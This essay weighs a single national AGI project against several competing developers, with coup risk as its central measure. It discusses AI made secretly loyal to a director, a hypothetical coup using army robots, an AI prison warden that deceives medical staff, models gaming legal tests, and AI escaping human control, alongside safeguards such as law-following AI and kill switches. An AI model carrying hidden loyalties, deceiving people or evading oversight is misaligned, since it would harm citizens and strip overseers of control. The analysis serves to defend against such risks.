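A merged project would have all the chips, researchers and money now divided among several developers. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose malpractice, and it would not need to sell its best systems to keep customers. Hadshar and Davidson also expect it to have closer ties to the government, because the president has limited time and would have fewer developers to deal with. The project could draw on the government's other resources, and the project and the government would be less able to restrain each other.

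Forethought's later report on coups gives three reasons why a single national project would make a coup easier. Secret loyalties would be harder to find, because the project would know far more than anyone else about hiding and detecting them, and no other developer would have an equally capable model to monitor its systems in use. A few people would be more likely to gain exclusive access to the best models, since the project would have no commercial reason to share them. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or a software flaw could affect every system they used.

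One scenario in the report combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project under a director with very broad authority, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has this AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders the army's robots to surround the White House. Because the government itself appointed the director, closing the private companies would not remove the danger from insiders.

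Competition can also help someone plotting a coup. Hadshar and Davidson note that a chief executive in a fierce race may find it easier to justify skipping the checks that would expose a secret loyalty.

### Racing and security

In "The Project", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a US government project by 2027 or 2028 and asserted that "no startup can handle superintelligence". Hadshar and Davidson don't think centralisation is inevitable, because a government can be deeply involved through contracts, and even very expensive training leaves room for a second developer if revenues are more than double the costs. But they take the arguments about racing and security seriously.

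A single project would have no domestic rival, so its leaders could slow down when they thought the danger was greatest. It might also build a longer lead over China by pooling the country's chips, and then use part of that lead to pause.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the gain from a single project would be large. Teams inside the project might still compete with one another, and regulation could also slow separate companies. China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. Stopping would also be politically harder if a government had created the project to beat China. Hadshar and Davidson accept that they would be wrong if regulation could not slow the companies, or if China could not speed up much in response.

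Forethought also expects a single project to be more bureaucratic. John Wentworth, replying to its note on the forum LessWrong, considered this the most important point because he thought centralisation would probably slow progress enormously. He gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many research groups learned quickly in the 1960s until the supporters of one large reactor design won most of the government money. Another reader thought fusion had stalled because engineers lacked good enough magnets and electronics. If Wentworth is right, a single project would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but also give China more time to catch up.

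Security is a stronger argument for a single project. If three developers have models of similar ability, a foreign spy agency needs to break into only one of them. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state without government help.

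Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could give that help to several developers, and that one large project would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. In the example, though, a single project would become the less secure option only if those attacks nearly tripled its risk. Hadshar and Davidson say that they are not security experts, and that their conclusion could change if only a single project could be made secure enough.

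### Three developers and three possible plotters

A single project would also leave fewer executives in a position to attempt a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the danger they pose in a future where the first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, soon becomes more powerful than any government. A private company's AI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and a chief executive might outwit the board or start ignoring it. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with the largest shareholders.

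For this scenario, the paper prefers a project led by several democratic governments, but does not claim this is best overall. It also accepts that a private company is the developer least likely to become so powerful, because its government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over.

The benefit of having fewer possible plotters can be put in numbers. Suppose each developer's leaders attempt a coup with probability a, whether there is one developer or three. An attempt succeeds with probability s₁ under a single project and s₃ when there are two rivals. If these probabilities are small, the total risk is about a × s₁ with one project and 3 × a × s₃ with three developers. Three developers are therefore safer only if

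s₃ < s₁ / 3

If each developer has a 5 per cent chance of a coup attempt (a), and an attempt within a single project has a 60 per cent chance of success (s₁), a single project carries a 3 per cent risk. Three developers carry the same total risk if each attempt has about a 20 per cent chance of success. If rivals only halved a plotter's chances, to 30 per cent, the total risk would be 4.4 per cent.

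The worst case is three equally capable developers whose leaders would not resist one another, because any of the three could then attempt a coup with little to stop it. If one developer is far ahead, the risk is close to that of a single project, because its rivals can do little to stop it but are also poorly placed to attempt a coup themselves.

The assumption that attempts are equally likely probably favours the single project. Forethought suggests that many possible plotters are opportunists, who would act only if they had a clear chance of success. A director who controlled all of a country's frontier AI would have a better chance than a chief executive with two strong rivals, and the post would attract people who want power. If the director were twice as likely to attempt a coup as each chief executive, s₃ would only have to be below two thirds of s₁. Careful vetting of the director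 would have the opposite effect.

The head of state is a possible plotter under either arrangement. The table adds a government faction that also has a 5 per cent chance of attempting a coup. The faction's chance of success is 60 per cent if it needs help from only one developer and 20 per cent if it needs help from most of them. All the figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Risk from insiders | Risk from a faction | Total |
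|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Three developers; insiders' chances halved; faction needs most of them | 4.4% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Three developers; insiders' chances halved; faction needs only one | 4.4% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Three developers; insiders' chances cut to 10%; faction needs only one | 1.5% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

Three developers can protect less well against insiders than a single project and still be safer overall, as long as a faction planning a coup cannot get what it needs from the most willing company.

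### Oversight by a board, Congress and the courts

Hadshar and Davidson asked what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. They had seen no plan that came close to answering this, though they would change their minds if someone produced one. A plan's strength depends on what a director or a president would have to do to get around it.

The most familiar designs for a national project divide authority. Forethought's coup report recommends oversight by legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied nations. Appointing or dismissing the project's top officials could require the legislature's approval, and especially risky decisions could require several officials to agree.

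Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, describes the internal checks in more detail. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems are allowed to do. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Employees could object anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Urgent warnings could follow the model of CRITIC, a US intelligence alert system that in its first year cut the time alerts took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

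These arrangements would help most while the project needed many people. A director who wanted to start a forbidden training run would have to persuade engineers to defy the board, and any of them could report it. Once AI did the engineering, the director might need only obedient AI. The warnings would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch and two internal teams. If the plotters were among those officials, they would learn of a dangerous new capability before Congress did, so Congress would need to receive the warnings directly.

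### A project shared with allies

A president would find it harder to dismiss allied governments than to dismiss a board. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a body modelled on Intelsat, which countries set up to run communications satellites together. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

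The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so it could take any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, including any change to the limits on whom the AI may obey, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. A president who wanted the AI to be loyal to the White House would therefore need nearly 15 more percentage points of the vote and the support of at least five other founders.

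Votes can be ignored, so the proposal also gives the allies physical control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founding country a part.

One method the proposal mentions, Shamir's secret sharing, can split the encryption key so that no founder can use it alone. To require six of the nine founders, the designers would choose a random curve

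f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

in which k is the key, and give each founder one point on it. Any six points determine the whole curve and so reveal k, while five points reveal nothing about it. (In practice the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

This would protect stored weights better than a model in use, because a computer has to put the weights together to run the model. A US faction could seize a data centre in the United States while the model was running there, and the allies would then have to use their kill switches before the faction disconnected the switches. The proposal concedes that the United States might not accept foreign switches on its own data centres, and suggests as an alternative that each founder could destroy only its own chips. But that would leave an American faction in control of the American half of the chips.

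The proposal's author has grown more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. The author also worries that the project would be more bureaucratic and concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

### Private sellers and a project that only does initial training

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. That would give courts, newspapers and opposition parties access to powerful AI. But the project could later raise its prices, withdraw its best models or favour companies that supported the government. Companies that had only adapted the project's models might also lack the skills and chips to train their own if it cut them off.

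A more ambitious design would limit the project to initial training and safety tests. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would do the later training and sell the results. Later training adds a great deal of capability, so the project would not have the strongest finished systems as long as it kept to these limits. It would need staff, chips and time to do the later training itself, and inspectors could look for all three.

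This design protects less against secret loyalties. If an insider planted one during initial training, every company's products would inherit it from the shared model. The companies could at least examine the weights, and several teams would have a commercial reason to do so. The government would still need AI from outside the project to check their findings.

### Whether licence conditions would hold any better

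A licensed developer could also break the rules by hiding a training run from inspectors, and one far enough ahead might defy the regulator openly. But licensing has an advantage against insiders because the people enforcing the rules do not work for the developer. They can call on the police and use a rival's AI to investigate. In a single project, the overseers would belong to the same government as the people they oversee, and they might depend on the project's own AI. The advantage of licensing shrinks as the leading developer gets further ahead of its rivals.

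The difference is smaller against a government faction, because a powerful government might also ignore the laws that protect a licence holder. A president might even be able to create a single project without closing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct supplies it needs for national defence, could allow a president to take so many chips that nobody else could do frontier training. It is disputed whether the president could do this without Congress or the courts. A licensing law could forbid it, but would work only if the government obeyed that law.

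A faction would still face more obstacles with several developers. It might be able to take control of a single project just by replacing the director, whereas with several developers it would have to coerce or seize organisations with their own staff, data centres, customers and lawyers, and the public would probably notice.

Forethought gives reasons to think that imperfect rules are worth having whether there is a single national project or several developers. Some safeguards give other powerful people a say, and those people will resist losing it. A leader will also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Rules can also remove easy opportunities that might tempt someone who would never have planned a coup from the start.

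### AI that refuses illegal orders

Some safeguards work the same way whether there is one developer or several. A developer can require more approvals for projects that use more computing power. It can hire a team to try to plant a secret loyalty in its AI and see whether anyone notices. Forethought also suggests configuring AI to alert independent outsiders if someone asks it to help with a coup.

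The most important of these safeguards is to train AI to obey the law even when its owner orders otherwise. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for high-stakes work, especially in government. Under the proposal, AI agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The paper calls agents without that limit "AI henchmen".

Human officials who break the law risk prison, lawsuits and disgrace. An AI henchman risks none of these, and its main reason to obey the law is to keep its boss out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by secretly stopping their medicine, so that the prisoner loses their sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but not an AI warden that deceived the medical staff into doing the same thing, because an AI is not a legal person. The medical staff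 would not have known, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner might have no remedy.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that punishment may not work on very capable AI. People may be unable to disable such a system, and it may not care about the things that deter humans. An AI that treated the law as binding in itself would comply even if nobody could punish it.

Law-following AI would be a serious obstacle to a head of state who openly commands every system, a threat that dividing supply among developers does little to prevent. Soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order today, and such AI would preserve some of that resistance once their work is automated. But it would not refuse lawful orders, and in an executive coup, a leader with a compliant legislature changes the law first. Some dangerous acts, such as planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, may not be illegal.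 Forethought therefore recommends further rules, for example that government AI must not serve a party's interests. More speculatively, it suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home.

Somebody also has to decide what the law means when authorities disagree. An AI trained to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give those people too much power. An AI that always deferred to a court would let the judges stage a coup, whereas a human army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the right to govern. If the AI relied on its own reading, a plotter might find a loophole it accepted. Forethought mainly advises testing models on a very wide range of strange and disputed cases before relying on them.

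### Who would check that the AI obeys the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that AI agents will follow the law before giving them official power. In a longer article, O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring agents to reach a minimum score on a test before deployment. They don't think lawsuits afterward would be enough, because government immunity is broad.

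More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that the threat of liability would restrain government AI less than it restrains human officials. Legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle, since OpenAI's o3 had already earned several A+ grades on law school exams by then. Testing is harder because questions can leak into training data, developers can train models to do well on a known test, and laws differ between jurisdictions. The participants also doubted that AI should enforce every rule perfectly, because legislators wrote many rules without expecting anyone to apply them so strictly.

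A model could pass a test of legal knowledge while secretly serving someone else, so testers would also have to search for secret loyalties. If there were several developers, testers could use a rival's model for this, but a single project might leave them with only its own AI. Law-following AI can work with any number of developers, but it is therefore easier to verify when there are several.

Allied governments or Congress could fill part of this gap by maintaining an independent laboratory with enough chips and staff to train its own auditing models. The laboratory would need an exemption from any ban on training outside the project. But if its models were good enough to audit the project's, the country would have something close to a second frontier developer.

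### If AI escaping human control is the greater danger

One reader who replied to Forethought's note on LessWrong argued that it matters less how many people could command AI if the more likely disaster is that AI escapes human control altogether, since a coup plotter needs AI that obeys. The reader thought the quality of the first project to build such AI would matter far more than the number of projects. Another reader argued that both security and secrecy would be worse with several projects, because overall security is only as good as that of the weakest one.

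Having more developers could make it more likely that a dangerous AI system escapes human control. Developers that fear being overtaken have less time for safety work, and each additional developer is another organisation that could make a fatal mistake. If three developers each had an independent 4 per cent chance of losing control of such a system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 11.5 per cent. A single project could therefore be more than twice as risky as any one of them and still be safer than the three together. But developers that use similar methods may all fail in the same way, so having three may add less risk than in this example.

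Hadshar and Davidson accept that this danger could outweigh the risk of concentrated power, but they doubt that it does, partly because they put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent. They have not modelled the trade-off.

Suppose a single project would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth and raise the risk of a coup by 3 percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control would otherwise be 5 per cent, the project prevents 1 point of risk and adds 3, so it is a mistake. If that risk would otherwise be 50 per cent, the project prevents 10 points and is worth it. The break-even point is 15 per cent. People who agree about the risk of a coup can therefore disagree about centralisation because they disagree about how hard AI is to control.

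The estimate of a fifth may be too high, because a race with China could cancel much of the benefit. Licensing can also provide some of this benefit without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several projects could be required to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI, which would slow them all at the same time.

A single project would reduce the risk only if its leaders used their freedom from competition to be careful. One LessWrong reader opposed starting a national project in the near future because they expected the president to appoint someone who would neither understand nor care about the dangers. A careless chief executive is also dangerous, but a regulator can stop that company while the others continue. If the director of the only project were careless, the government would have to overrule its own appointee or stop the country's frontier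 development.
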